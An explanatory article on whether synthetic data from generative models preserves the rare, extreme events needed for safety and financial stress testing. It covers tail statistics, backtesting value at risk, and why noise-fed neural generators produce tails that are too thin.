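# Synthetic data for training and stress testing: does it keep the rare events that matter for safety?

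## What synthetic data is for, and why rare events are hard to keep

Synthetic data are records, scenes or text produced by a model or simulator rather than observed. A bank can produce ten thousand simulated trading days, a car company can produce simulated traffic, and a software company can produce questions that customers might ask a chatbot. The model that produces the data is called the generator. Most generators either turn random noise into an example or build the example piece by piece, drawing each piece at random with probabilities that depend on the earlier pieces.

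Statisticians first proposed synthetic data to protect privacy, so that a hospital, for example, could release invented patient records that resemble its real ones. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) reviews later work, much of which has little to do with privacy. Engineers now add generated records to real ones when they have too few, and train a second system on the mixture. The generated records need not match real frequencies for this purpose. A team building a fraud detector may generate only fraudulent transactions, because the detector already has plenty of honest ones to learn from.

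A stress test tries a system under rare or severe conditions. When the test uses synthetic data, a mistake in the data becomes a mistake about how safe the system is. Stress tests are used for probing, which means finding out whether a failure can happen at all, and for rate estimation, which means finding out how often it will happen in use. Probing only requires the dangerous cases to appear in the data, so it does no harm if storms, for example, are a thousand times too common. For rate estimation, the cases must appear as often as they do in the world, or the tester must know how much the generator exaggerates their frequency and weight the results to correct for it, a method called importance sampling.

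The two jobs are easy to confuse. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of methods for generating rare events, includes among its metrics the coverage rate, which is the share of generated scenarios that meet a stated condition for being extreme. In its example, the condition is a wind speed above the 99th percentile, and the survey concludes that a model underrepresents extremes if 8 of 100 generated samples meet it. That criticism is fair if the tester asked only for extreme winds. But if the samples are meant to match real frequencies, the model produces extreme winds eight times too often, because by definition 1 per cent of real winds exceed the 99th percentile.

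### Three senses of "tail"

The tail of a distribution is its low-probability part, and people use the word for three different things. The most familiar is an extreme value, such as a river three metres above its usual winter level. The second is a rare combination of ordinary values. A height of 150 centimetres is ordinary, and so is a European shoe size of 45, but few people have both. The third is a rare kind of event, such as a loose horse on a motorway, which most drivers never encounter. A generator can handle one of these well and another badly, so a claim that it "captures the tail" means little unless the writer specifies which kind.

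Extremes can also coincide, and then the first two senses overlap. Suppose the operator of an electricity grid worries about days that are among both the stillest 1 per cent and the darkest 1 per cent, when neither wind nor sun delivers much power. If stillness and darkness are independent, such a day has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and comes about once in 27 years, but if they always occur together, it comes three or four times a year. A synthetic data generator could reproduce wind and sunshine perfectly, each on its own, and still get the frequency of these days wrong by a factor of 100. Gu and colleagues describe a measure of this dependence, the extremal correlation coefficient, which is the probability that one quantity is extreme given that the other is, in the limit as the threshold for "extreme" moves outwards. It runs from 0, where extremes coincide no more often than by chance,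 to 1.

The u-quantile of a quantity is the value below which a proportion u of the data falls, so the 0.99 quantile is the 99th percentile. Distributions differ in how fast the remaining probability falls beyond the high quantiles. *From Bits to Insights* (2023) adopts the definition that a distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x), the probability of exceeding x, falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−μx) with μ > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

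*Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) gives an equivalent test, in which X is light-tailed if, for some t > 0, the average of e^(tX) is a finite number c. Whenever X exceeds x, e^(tX) exceeds e^(tx), so P(X > x) · e^(tx) is at most c, and therefore P(X > x) ≤ c · e^(−tx). If the average is infinite for every t > 0, no such exponential bound exists and the tail is heavy.

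Extreme values are much more likely under a heavy-tailed distribution than a light-tailed one. Suppose a quantity exceeds some level once in 1,000 observations. If it follows an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, it exceeds twice that level once in a million observations. If it follows a Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed, and the tail falls as 1/x², it exceeds twice that level once in 4,000. The normal distribution has an even lighter tail than the exponential, and *Economic Networks* (2022) puts the chance of a draw more than three standard deviations above its mean at about 0.0014. Researchers have observed heavy tails in hundreds of applications across physics, biology and computer science, according to *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* by Nair, Wierman and Zwart.

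A light-tailed quantity can still be dangerous. Anything with an upper limit is light-tailed, including the water level in a tank that cannot overfill, but a full tank may be the dangerous state. The definition also doesn't apply to the horse, because there is no scale along which to measure how fast horses become improbable.

### What a finite sample leaves out

A generator learns from records, and rare events are often missing from them. If an event has probability p, the chance that n independent records all lack it is (1 − p)^n. For a 1 in 10,000 event and 5,000 records, this is 0.9999^5000, or about 61 per cent. The event appears exactly once about 30 per cent of the time, and two or more times only 9 per cent of the time. So a developer whose records include the event usually has only one example, and cannot tell from it which features are essential to the event and which are incidental.

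The problem is worse when there are many kinds of rare event. If there are 1,000 kinds of mishap, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per record and no two in the same record, then a mishap occurs in a tenth of records on average. A sample of 5,000 records will contain around 500 mishaps, but on average about 607 of the 1,000 kinds will be missing from it.

The same formula also gives an upper bound on a system's failure rate after a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, because any higher rate would make a test without failures even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. For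 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures.

The rule is widely used in drug safety, where a trial of a few hundred patients can easily miss a side effect that will harm thousands. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise such trials, warns against reading "zero events detected" as proof that a drug does not cause the effect. It advises checking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that using the bound to assign a frequency to an effect that no trial observed can also make the effect look more common than it is. After 300 patients without the effect, the bound is 1 per cent, even if the true rate is one in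 a billion.

A more serious problem with synthetic trials is that the rule of three assumes trials come from the conditions of real use. When they come from a generator, the bound applies to the generator's version of the world. Suppose 5,000 real records contain no instance of a dangerous event, and a generator trained on them gives the event a probability of zero. A tester can run a million generated trials, see no failure from that cause, and compute a bound of 3 in a million. But the real records rule out only rates above 6 in 10,000, and the generated trials add no information about how often the event occurs.

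### Why training and scoring both neglect rare events

Suppose the records do contain the event. Ordinary training still gives the generator little reason to get it right. Training adjusts a model so as to reduce its average loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits each record, and the average splits into two parts:

average loss = (1 − p) · (loss on ordinary records) + p · (loss on rare records).

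An event of probability p therefore has weight p in the average. If p is 1 in 10,000, doing 0.01 better on the ordinary records offsets doing about 100 worse on the rare ones.

Many generators train on the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what occurred. If a generator makes a 1-in-10,000 event a hundred times too rare but is otherwise accurate, its average loss rises by about 0.0004, which few developers would notice. Putting the chance of heads on a fair coin at 51.3 per cent would raise a model's average loss by the same amount.

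With unlimited records and an unlimited model the neglect would disappear, because the lowest possible logarithmic loss belongs to the true distribution, tail included. Real training runs out of records, capacity or time, and errors then collect where they cost least. Gu and colleagues report the result for the two families of noise-fed generator that dominate their survey: both tend to produce typical samples from near the centre of the distribution. (Such generators can have a further limit, which comes from the noise itself.)

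One remedy is to give rare events more weight. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe generators that developers condition on the rare outcome, so that every sample is, for instance, a patient with the adverse reaction. Another scheme in their review, CoDSA, divides the range of the data into regions and generates a chosen number of records for each, however sparse the region was in reality. This is useful for both training and probing, but because the developer chooses the frequencies, nobody can read a failure rate from the results without reweighting them to match real frequencies. Conditioning also adds no information, so the generator must still learn what an adverse reaction looks like from the few patients who had one, unless it can also draw on data from the other patients.

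Developers usually judge a generator by how closely its output resembles real data, and the common scores are also averages, or close to it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, over all values x, between the share of real records at or below x and the share of synthetic records at or below x. If a generator drops a tail of probability p and is otherwise right, the gap can never exceed p. This suggests the statistic is poor at detecting a lost tail, although Gu and colleagues, who give the same formula, recommend it for extremes on the ground that it detects large discrepancies there. At the customary 5 per cent significance level, with equal numbers of real and synthetic records, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes roughly 37,000 records of each kind, and detecting a gap of 1 in 10,000 takes about 370 million.

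Other scores are not much better at detecting errors in rare events. A t-test only compares two means. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard score for generated images, compares the means and covariances of features that a neural network extracts, so two sets of images that agree in those get a perfect score even if their tails differ. The Wasserstein distance is more promising because it averages the distance between matching quantiles, and so takes account of how far off an extreme value is. But averaging also shrinks the effect of an error in a single rare value. If the worst day in 10,000 brings 300 millimetres of rain and the generator makes it 100, the distance grows by only 0.02 millimetres.

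The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average excess of the logarithmic loss over the best possible loss, becomes infinite if the generator gives zero probability to something that happens. Gu and colleagues count this as instability, but for safety purposes it seems more like a warning that the generator has missed an event. The warning appears only if the real test data contain that event, and 5,000 real test records will lack a 1-in-10,000 event 61 per cent of the time.

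Researchers have therefore built versions of these scores that look only at records beyond a high quantile, often the 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. These are clearly better, but they run into the same shortage of records, since only 50 of 5,000 lie beyond the 0.99 quantile. Researchers can get around this by generating as many records as they need from a distribution they define themselves. Gu and colleagues describe a test that uses a five-dimensional heavy-tailed distribution of this kind. The generator learns from 250 records, and its output is compared with 10,000 held back. A 1-in-1,000 event will probably be missing from the 250 but will appear about ten times in the 10,000. Success on an invented distribution shows that a method can work, but not whether it has worked on real data such as flood records.

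### Interpolation and extrapolation

Whether a generator can supply cases missing from its records depends on where those cases lie. Interpolation fills gaps between known examples. SMOTE, a classic interpolation technique, takes two similar records of the rare class, x and x′, and places a new one on the line between them, at x + λ(x′ − x) with λ between 0 and 1. The new record may be a combination that nobody has observed, but each of its values lies between those of the two original records. However many records SMOTE generates, none will contain a flood higher than the highest on file.

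To extrapolate beyond the known examples, a developer has to make assumptions. One comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima. For many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold follow a curve from the generalized Pareto family. A developer can fit that curve to the largest recorded values and extend it. The shape parameter determines whether the extended tail is heavy or comes to an end, but it has to be estimated from only the few observations above the threshold. Assumptions can also come from physical law. Gu and colleagues describe a flood generator whose loss includes conservation of mass and energy, so that training penalises water that appears from nowhere.

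It is harder to know how far to trust the result. Abdel-Azim and colleagues find that these methods depend heavily on prior knowledge of which variations are realistic, and that statistics still has no recognised account of when they work. Gu and colleagues describe a trade-off for developers, because a generator that stays close to the recorded extremes repeats them, while one that moves further away may produce impossible events.

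Neither method will generate a horse on the motorway if the records contain only cars. Somebody has to add it, either by writing a horse into a simulator or by using a model trained on much broader data. Large language models are the usual choice of model, because their training text covers many things that no test engineer has thought to list.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers often adjust the probabilities before the draw, which can make unlikely tokens even rarer or exclude them. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step, so a passage can be rare even if it contains no rare words. For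 example, a sequence of ten tokens, each drawn with a probability of 0.4, turns up about once in 10,000 attempts.

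## Market losses generated by variational autoencoders and LSTM networks

Banks have to estimate how much their trading portfolios could lose over the next day or the next two weeks. A common method that uses no generator is historical simulation. The bank applies each market movement from, for example, the last 251 trading days to its present portfolio and treats the 251 resulting profits and losses as equally likely. Ericson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative modeling for financial time series with application in VaR*, point out that this method can only replay what happened in its window, so it may describe the tail badly. If the worst daily fall of the past year was 4 per cent, historical simulation gives a fall of 7 per cent a probability of zero.

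A generator might supply the movements that the window lacks. "Encoded Value-at-Risk" (Arian, Moghimi and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt, uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) to generate market scenarios from the past returns (proportional price changes) of many shares. Later researchers added memory networks so that the generated days follow on from the days before them. Banks have a clear reason to want such a generator, but the losses they care about are the rarest in its training data.

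### Value at risk, expected shortfall and exceptions

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio will exceed with a stated small probability over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 99 per cent VaR of £10 million expects to lose more than that on one day in a hundred. Once a generator has produced enough outcomes, calculating VaR only requires sorting them. With 1,000 outcomes, the 95 per cent VaR is roughly the 50th worst, while the 99.9 per cent VaR depends on the worst one.

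VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond it are. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average of the losses that exceed VaR. If two portfolios both have a VaR of £10 million, but one typically loses £11 million when its losses exceed that level and the other loses £50 million, only ES distinguishes them. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (Zhao, Wong and colleagues, 2026) explains that international banking rules have moved from VaR to ES for this reason, as the main measure in banks' own market-risk models. ES is harder to estimate than VaR because it depends on every loss beyond the threshold.

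An exception is a day, or another period, on which the real loss exceeds the forecast VaR. To backtest a model, a bank compares past forecasts with what happened and counts the exceptions. The usual check is the Kupiec test. If there are n forecasts, each with a probability p of an exception, and x exceptions occur, the test computes

LR = 2 · [x · ln(x / np) + (n − x) · ln((1 − x/n) / (1 − p))],

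which is zero when the observed rate x/n equals p and grows as they move apart. At the customary 5 per cent significance level, the bank rejects the model if LR exceeds 3.84. The test takes no account of when the exceptions happened or how large the losses were.

### How a VAE produces a market day

In *A Variational Autoencoder Approach to Conditional Generation of Possible Future Volatility Surfaces*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2025) study the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Traders quote an option's price as an implied volatility, the volatility that makes the standard pricing formula match the market price. Implied volatility varies with the option's strike price and time to expiry, so each day's values form a surface. Chen and colleagues describe the surface with 25 numbers, for five strikes from 70 to 130 per cent of the index and five expiry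 times from one month to two years. A trader who holds options gains or loses when the surface moves, and so wants to know what it could look like tomorrow.

A VAE consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes the 25 numbers and compresses them into five latent variables. For each latent variable it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and a program then draws a value z = μ + σ · ε, where ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The decoder takes the five values of z and tries to rebuild the original 25 numbers. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

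loss = reconstruction error + b · (Kullback–Leibler divergence).

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt surface. The divergence measures how far the encoder's distributions are from the standard normal. Each latent variable contributes ½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. To generate a new surface, the developer leaves out the encoder, draws the latent variables from the standard normal distribution, and passes them to the decoder. The divergence term is meant to make these draws land in regions covered in the decoder's training.

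The choice of b affects the tail. A large b forces the encoder to map every day close to the same standard normal distribution, so a crash gets much the same latent values as an ordinary bad day. The decoder cannot separate the two, so it minimises the squared error by producing something in between. Chen and colleagues say the resulting synthetic data lacks "extreme and unrealistic differences" from what was observed. A stress test needs the extreme differences, although a developer who wants typical days may welcome their absence.

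A small b causes a different problem. The encoder can place a crash far from everything else, say at μ = 4, and the decoder can still rebuild it accurately, but a standard normal variable exceeds 4 only about once in 32,000 draws. If crashes made up 1 in 1,000 of the recorded days, such a generator would produce them about 30 times too rarely, even though it reconstructed those days with little error. Chen and colleagues set b to 0.00001. On the days they held back for choosing the model, the divergence term made up only about 3 per cent of the total loss, so it constrained the encoder only weakly.

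The decoder can also lose some of the spread by itself. For a given z, the output with the lowest squared error is the average of all the records that share that z, and the scatter around this average disappears unless the developer adds it back. If the latent variables account for 88 per cent of the variance in returns, the generated returns have √0.88, or about 94 per cent, of the real volatility. Hounwanou and Gaba (2025), in *Deep Generative Models for Synthetic Financial Data*, trained a VAE on daily S&P 500 returns from 2000 to 2024 and got a volatility of 1.19 per cent a day, about 94 per cent of the real figure of 1.27. They did not test whether lost scatter caused the shortfall, but they found that the VAE smoothed out extreme movements.

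### Memory and recent volatility

Markets have calm and turbulent spells that last for weeks or months, but a plain VAE learns a single distribution for all of them. For example, daily returns in a market might have a standard deviation of 0.8 per cent on 90 per cent of days and 2.4 per cent on the rest, with the turbulent days bunched together and returns normally distributed within each group. The 99 per cent VaR over all days would be about 3.1 per cent. A bank that used this figure every day would see the right number of exceptions over the long run and pass the Kupiec test. But nearly all the exceptions would come in turbulent spells, when losses would exceed VaR on one day in ten.

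The remedy is to make the forecast depend on recent conditions. Ericson and colleagues describe a simple method that does this without a neural network, called filtered historical simulation. The bank divides each past return by its estimate of the volatility on that day, then multiplies by its forecast of tomorrow's volatility. A 2 per cent fall on a day with a volatility of 1 per cent becomes a 6 per cent fall if tomorrow's volatility is 3 per cent. The method can therefore produce losses larger than any in the window.

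In a conditional VAE, both networks receive the recent conditions as an additional input, so the same random draw can become a mild day in a calm market and a severe one in a turbulent market. The conditions may be a single number, such as last month's volatility, or a whole sequence of earlier days. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network is a way of handling the sequence. It goes through the days in order and carries forward a set of numbers called the cell state. On each day t it computes

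c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · c̃(t), and h(t) = o(t) · tanh(c(t)),

where c(t) is the cell state, c̃(t) is a candidate update calculated from the new day, and h(t) is the output. The three gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from the new day and its own previous output. They control how much of the old state survives, how much of the update enters, and how much of the result the network passes on. If f stays at 0.95, for example, 60 per cent of a shock remains in the cell state after ten days and 5 per cent after sixty.

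Chen and colleagues use an LSTM in the encoder, another in the decoder and a third in a "context encoder", which summarises the recent days in another five numbers per day. To generate tomorrow's surface, they run the last five days through the encoder and keep the mean values of the latent variables. For tomorrow, they draw five latent values from the standard normal distribution. The decoder's LSTM then works through the five past days, using their latent values and summaries, and continues into tomorrow, where it outputs a surface and an index return. Repeating the draw gives another possible tomorrow from the same past. The LSTM moves forward in time, so information from later days cannot leak into earlier ones, and the number of weights does not grow with the length of the history.

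This memory is short in practice, because Chen and colleagues trained the model on sequences of four to ten days. It could therefore use at most nine earlier days. This limit may matter less than it seems, since the surface already contains the market's forecast of volatility.

The LSTM also limits how large a loss the decoder can generate. Tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, so every component of h does too. In Chen and colleagues' decoder, everything random passes through h before the last layers turn it into a surface and a return. Once training has fixed the weights of those layers, the model cannot produce a loss above a certain size, whatever random values are drawn. That limit may be far above any loss that could occur in a real market, but nothing in the training ensures this.

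The published tests of the model mostly cover the middle of the distribution. Chen and colleagues compared each day's real surface with the surface the decoder produces when the new latent values are all zero, the most likely draw. For strikes equal to the index level, their conditioned model accounts for 90 to 97 per cent of the variation. For one-month options with strikes 30 per cent below the index, where implied volatility reflects the cost of insurance against a crash, it accounts for 33 per cent. They attribute the worst errors to unreliable or missing market prices, which is plausible, but a bank that sells such insurance is exposed to that part of the surface.

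The error on index returns also grew in harder conditions, from about 0.75 per cent on a typical day in the validation period (2015 to 2019) to about 1.2 per cent in the test period, which includes the crash of March 2020. The paper's main claim is that features of the generated surfaces predict with about 60 per cent accuracy whether the index will rise over the next five days. But the same classifier scored only about 0.51 on a measure of how well it separates rises from falls, where guessing scores 0.5. Always predicting a rise would probably have been about as accurate. None of the tests counts exceptions, so they don't show whether the model would give a bank an adequate VaR.

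### How much a backtest can reveal

Counting exceptions would help to answer that, but the count is hard to interpret at extreme levels. In an invented example, a conditional VAE learns from 250 days of data and then produces 50,000 possible results for the next ten days, which a bank uses to estimate VaR and ES. The bank repeats this for 4,000 test days on each of eight datasets.

At the 99 per cent level the model has 303 exceptions in total, compared with an average of 320 for a correct model. At 99.9 per cent it has 21, compared with 32. The bank might conclude that its estimates are cautious.

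The result at 99 per cent gives little support for that conclusion. Even if exceptions were independent, a correct model would produce a count that differs from the expected 320 by 17 or more about a third of the time, so 303 is consistent with a correct VaR. The result at 99.9 per cent is harder to interpret. The 250 days of training data contain only 25 separate ten-day periods, and a loss that occurs once in 1,000 such periods will be absent from all 25 about 97.5 per cent of the time. The generator therefore nearly always has to extrapolate, and drawing 50,000 outcomes from it reduces only the sampling error in the VaR estimate.

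Each dataset has 4,000 test days, so 4 exceptions are expected at the 99.9 per cent level. The Kupiec test rejects a model at that level if there are no exceptions or at least 9. Suppose a generator's VaR is so low that exceptions happen twice as often as they should, which raises the expected number to 8. If exceptions are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of 9 or more is only about 41 per cent, so the test misses the error more often than not. At the 99 per cent level, where 40 exceptions are expected, the test would almost certainly detect a doubled exception rate.

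Exceptions do not arrive independently. If the bank makes a new ten-day forecast every day, the periods overlap, and one terrible day falls inside ten of them. The 4,000 test days contain only about 400 separate ten-day periods. For a 90 per cent chance of noticing that the exception rate has doubled, a tester needs about 13 expected exceptions. At the 99.9 per cent level, that requires around 13,000 independent periods, or more than 500 years of trading in ten-day periods that do not overlap.

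Pooling the eight datasets helps, though less than the totals suggest. Together they had 21 exceptions, against 32 expected. If exceptions were independent, a correct model would produce 21 or fewer only about 2.6 per cent of the time, which would support the view that the generator is too cautious. But if exceptions come in clusters of three, the total typically varies by about 10 rather than 6, and a shortfall of 11 is unremarkable. Crashes that hit several markets at once would increase this variation further. The total still makes it unlikely that the generator badly understates risk overall.

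The total count of exceptions is much weaker evidence about any single dataset, since VaR estimates that are too high for seven datasets can hide one that is too low for the eighth. The count also does not test ES. If the losses beyond VaR on one dataset were larger on average than the ES estimate, the bank would be underestimating its worst losses, and counting exceptions could not reveal the error.

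### Fourteen models at Wells Fargo

A backtest compares a generator's forecasts with real losses, but a bank also needs to know whether the generator is better than what it already uses. Ericson and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo addressed this by comparing 14 models of interest rates. Two were versions of historical simulation. Six were conventional statistical models, among them GARCH, in which today's variance is a weighted sum of a constant, yesterday's variance and the square of yesterday's shock. The other six were neural networks. Four of these were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a second network, the discriminator, is trained to tell generated data from real data, while the generator is trained to make that harder. The other two were a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, and a conditional VAE for time series,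 to which the researchers added LSTM layers.

The neural networks received ten days of interest rates for nine loan periods and generated the next ten days. Ericson and colleagues combined three kinds of measure into one score: how close the generated distribution was to the real one, how realistically movements on successive days were related, and how well the model did in a backtest. The best performers were historical simulation, GARCH and a conditional Wasserstein GAN. The conditional VAE was not among them, although it used an LSTM and recent history. The researchers warn that the ranking depends on which measures are used and how they are combined.

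The test favoured the neural networks, which makes this result worse for them. For one of the main datasets, Ericson and colleagues cut the record into 3,530 overlapping windows of 20 days and randomly assigned 80 per cent of them to training. A test window shares 19 of its 20 days with each of its neighbours, and there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one neighbour was in the training set. The backtest used every available date, including those in the training data, and they acknowledge that it was not strictly out of sample. The networks were therefore largely tested on days they had already trained on. Historical simulation, which needs no training and only looks back from each date, still finished among the best. The Wasserstein GAN's success needs to be confirmed on data it has not seen.

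Ericson and colleagues also tested the models on simulated interest rates, for which they knew the true process. They generated 30 years of daily data with a GARCH model and drew the shocks from either a normal distribution or Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The t distribution is heavy-tailed, and the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x³. The models performed differently when the data had heavy tails. A bank therefore can't assume that a model that does well in an ordinary market will rank as highly in one where extreme movements are common.

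Given such results, it is not surprising that firms do not yet use generative methods widely, as a CFA Institute report on synthetic data in investment management notes. The report nevertheless describes the academic research as promising.

### Checking risk where data are plentiful

Some recent studies avoid the shortage of extreme losses by checking VaR only at the 95 per cent level, where losses should exceed the one-day VaR about once a month. Hounwanou and Gaba compared their VAE with TimeGAN, a GAN designed for sequences. The real S&P 500 data had a 95 per cent VaR of 2.11 per cent and an ES of 2.88 per cent. TimeGAN gave 2.05 and 2.79 per cent, while the VAE gave 1.92 and 2.63 per cent, both about 9 per cent too low. Hounwanou and Gaba conclude that synthetic data can substitute for real data in risk simulation, particularly when the model captures how the market moves over time.

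The evidence doesn't support this for rare losses. Hounwanou and Gaba describe computing VaR and ES with a formula based on the normal distribution, which makes both depend only on the mean and the volatility, not on the shape of the tail. Their figures do not quite fit the formula. With a mean near zero, it would give a 95 per cent ES of about 1.25 times the VaR, but their ES is about 1.37 times the VaR. This ratio is almost the same for the real data and both generators, however, so the comparison mainly shows that the VAE made the market too calm overall.

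Even an exact match in VaR at 95 per cent, the level that the study checked, would not show that a generator reproduces more extreme losses. If two markets both have a 95 per cent VaR of 2 per cent, the 99.9 per cent VaR is about 3.8 per cent in a market with normal returns and about 8.7 per cent in one whose returns follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. A generator trained on the second market could produce normal returns and still match its 95 per cent VaR exactly.

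To get more varied scenarios, the Japanese exchange group JPX used a VAE to generate prices for interest-rate futures. Its white paper compares the VAE with principal component analysis, a standard technique that describes each day's movement as a mixture of a few typical patterns. The VAE's scenarios were more diverse and changed the estimated risk of the test portfolios more. This is useful to a clearing house for finding weaknesses in a portfolio, but it does not show that the VAE's risk estimate was more accurate, because scenarios can also be diverse in ways that real markets are not.

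Researchers have also built VAEs that generate returns from macroeconomic indicators alone, without past returns. A user can ask what might happen to a portfolio if, for instance, inflation and unemployment both rose sharply. This suits probing, because the user chooses the scenario and doesn't need to know its probability. But the most interesting combinations of indicators have occurred once or never, so the answer depends on how the network extrapolates from milder years, and there are few or no real outcomes to check it against.

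### Training for the tail, and where to stop

Tail-GAN, which Rama Cont developed with Cucuringu, Xu and Zhang (2025), takes a more direct approach by basing the generator's loss on VaR and ES. This requires a score, a penalty calculated from a forecast and an outcome, that is lowest on average when the forecast is correct. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if such a score exists.

VaR is elicitable, meaning that there is a penalty whose average is lowest when the forecast equals the true VaR. Let x be a day's profit, let v be the forecast of the level that profits fall below with probability α, and let the penalty be (1 − α) · (v − x) if x is below v and α · (x − v) otherwise. A small increase in v changes the average penalty in proportion to P(x < v) − α, so the average is lowest where P(x < v) = α, which is the definition of VaR.

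There is no such score for ES alone, but there is one for VaR and ES together. Write e for the forecast of the average profit on days when profits fall below v, so that both v and e are normally negative. One suitable score is

v/e + ln(−e) − max(v − x, 0) / (α · e).

If v is correct, the average of this score is E/e + ln(−e), where E is the true ES on the same scale, and it is lowest when e = E. Tail-GAN's generator produces price paths, and the program applies a set of trading strategies to them. Training rewards paths whose VaR and ES score well against the real profits of those strategies. It therefore targets only the tail, which an ordinary loss function gives very little weight, but it has no more real trading losses to learn from.

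Zhao and colleagues looked at another source of error, the choice of checkpoint. Training changes a network's weights in many small, partly random steps, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. They usually generate all the data from one late checkpoint. Rare events contribute little to the training signal, so how often the model generates them can change from one checkpoint to the next, while the ordinary days stay much the same. Two banks with the same data and the same kind of model could then report different risks because they stopped training at different times.

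Their remedy, Diachronic Sample Integration, leaves the training as it is and draws the synthetic data from many checkpoints, typically 20, instead of one. Zhao and colleagues show that the expected squared error in a tail estimate depends on

(persistent bias)² + (variance between checkpoints) / K,

plus the error from generating only a finite number of outcomes. K is the effective number of checkpoints. If their errors are unrelated, K is close to the number used, and if the errors always move together it is close to 1, so that pooling achieves nothing.

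They tested the idea on an invented five-asset market, where they knew the true VaR and ES, and on prices of five securities traded on Nasdaq. Each method used 1,000 outcomes to estimate the 95 per cent VaR and ES of 65 trading strategies. The last column below shows how often the Kupiec coverage test rejected the VaR estimates on the invented market.

| Method | Average error, invented market (%) | Average error, Nasdaq (%) | Rejected by coverage test (%) |
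|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 3.4 | 11.4 | 17.19 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 17.3 | 29.9 | 70.35 |
| Tail-GAN | 5.1 | 12.1 | 33.55 |
| Diffusion model, single checkpoint | 7.7 | 22.3 | 53.62 |
| Diffusion model, pooled checkpoints | 3.7 | 10.6 | 20.26 |
| Reference estimates | 3.1 | 2.6 | 16.32 |

Pooling roughly halved the diffusion model's error on both markets, which is strong evidence that much of the error came from the choice of checkpoint. (The paper's text gives 10.8 instead of 10.6 for the Nasdaq result.) Tail-GAN's loss function also worked, giving less than half the error of the Wasserstein GAN. But historical simulation again did about as well as the best generator, so a bank that wanted only these numbers would have had little reason to train a network. Historical simulation was slightly better on the invented market and slightly worse on Nasdaq, and both differences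 were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

The Nasdaq test was also mild. The training data came from November 2019 and the test data from the first week of December, and each outcome covered 15 minutes of trading. The tail was therefore the worst 5 per cent of 15-minute periods within a few weeks, three months before the markets crashed in March 2020. Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern of improvement at the 99 per cent level, but using a higher level does not test the method on a crash, because the data do not contain one.

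Pooling did little for the two GANs. Tail-GAN's checkpoints tended to make the same errors, so their effective number was only about 15 per cent of the number used, compared with 95 per cent for the diffusion model. The Wasserstein GAN's checkpoints mostly erred in the same direction, so averaging did not remove the bias. Pooling would also fail to restore a VAE's extreme losses if they were missing from every checkpoint. This could happen if the decoder smoothed out crashes at every stage of training, or if the VAE could only turn normal noise into light-tailed output, as a theorem implies for many common networks. Chen and colleagues list replacing the normal distribution of their latent variables as future work.

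## Why a generator fed with ordinary noise produces tails that are too thin

The Cauchy distribution has a single peak, like the normal distribution, but much heavier tails. Its probability of exceeding x falls only as 1/x, so slowly that the distribution has no mean. *Pareto GAN* (Huster, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) tested generative adversarial networks (GANs) on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions. One generator was fed uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value between two fixed limits. It roughly reproduced the two peaks, but every sample lay between about −15 and 15. A standard Cauchy variable falls outside that range about 4 per cent of the time.

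Better training might have moved the cut-off but could not have removed it, because it results from the noise and from a property that nearly all neural networks share.

### How far a network can stretch its noise

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for all x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|.

The Lipschitz constant L limits how steep the function can be. If L is 10, two inputs that differ by 1 give outputs that differ by at most 10. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These operations all have limited slope, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives one for the whole network, as long as the number of layers and the weights are finite.

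This explains the cut-off. If the noise z never exceeds c in size, f(z) never lies further than L · c from f(0).

Normal noise has no upper limit, so there is no cut-off, but the output is still light-tailed. To prove this for a single noise variable, set y = 0 in the definition, which gives |f(z) − f(0)| ≤ L|z|. The output can therefore exceed x only if |z| exceeds (x − f(0))/L. A standard normal variable exceeds a in size with probability at most e^(−a²/2), so for any x above f(0),

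P(f(z) > x) ≤ P(|z| > (x − f(0))/L) ≤ e^(−(x − f(0))²/(2L²)).

The exponent contains x², so the right-hand side eventually falls faster than any exponential e^(−μx). The same argument works for the lower tail.

With f(0) = 0 and L = 10, the output can exceed 50 only if |z| exceeds 5, which has a probability of about 6 in 10 million. A standard Cauchy variable exceeds 50 with a probability of about 0.6 per cent, more than 10,000 times as often.

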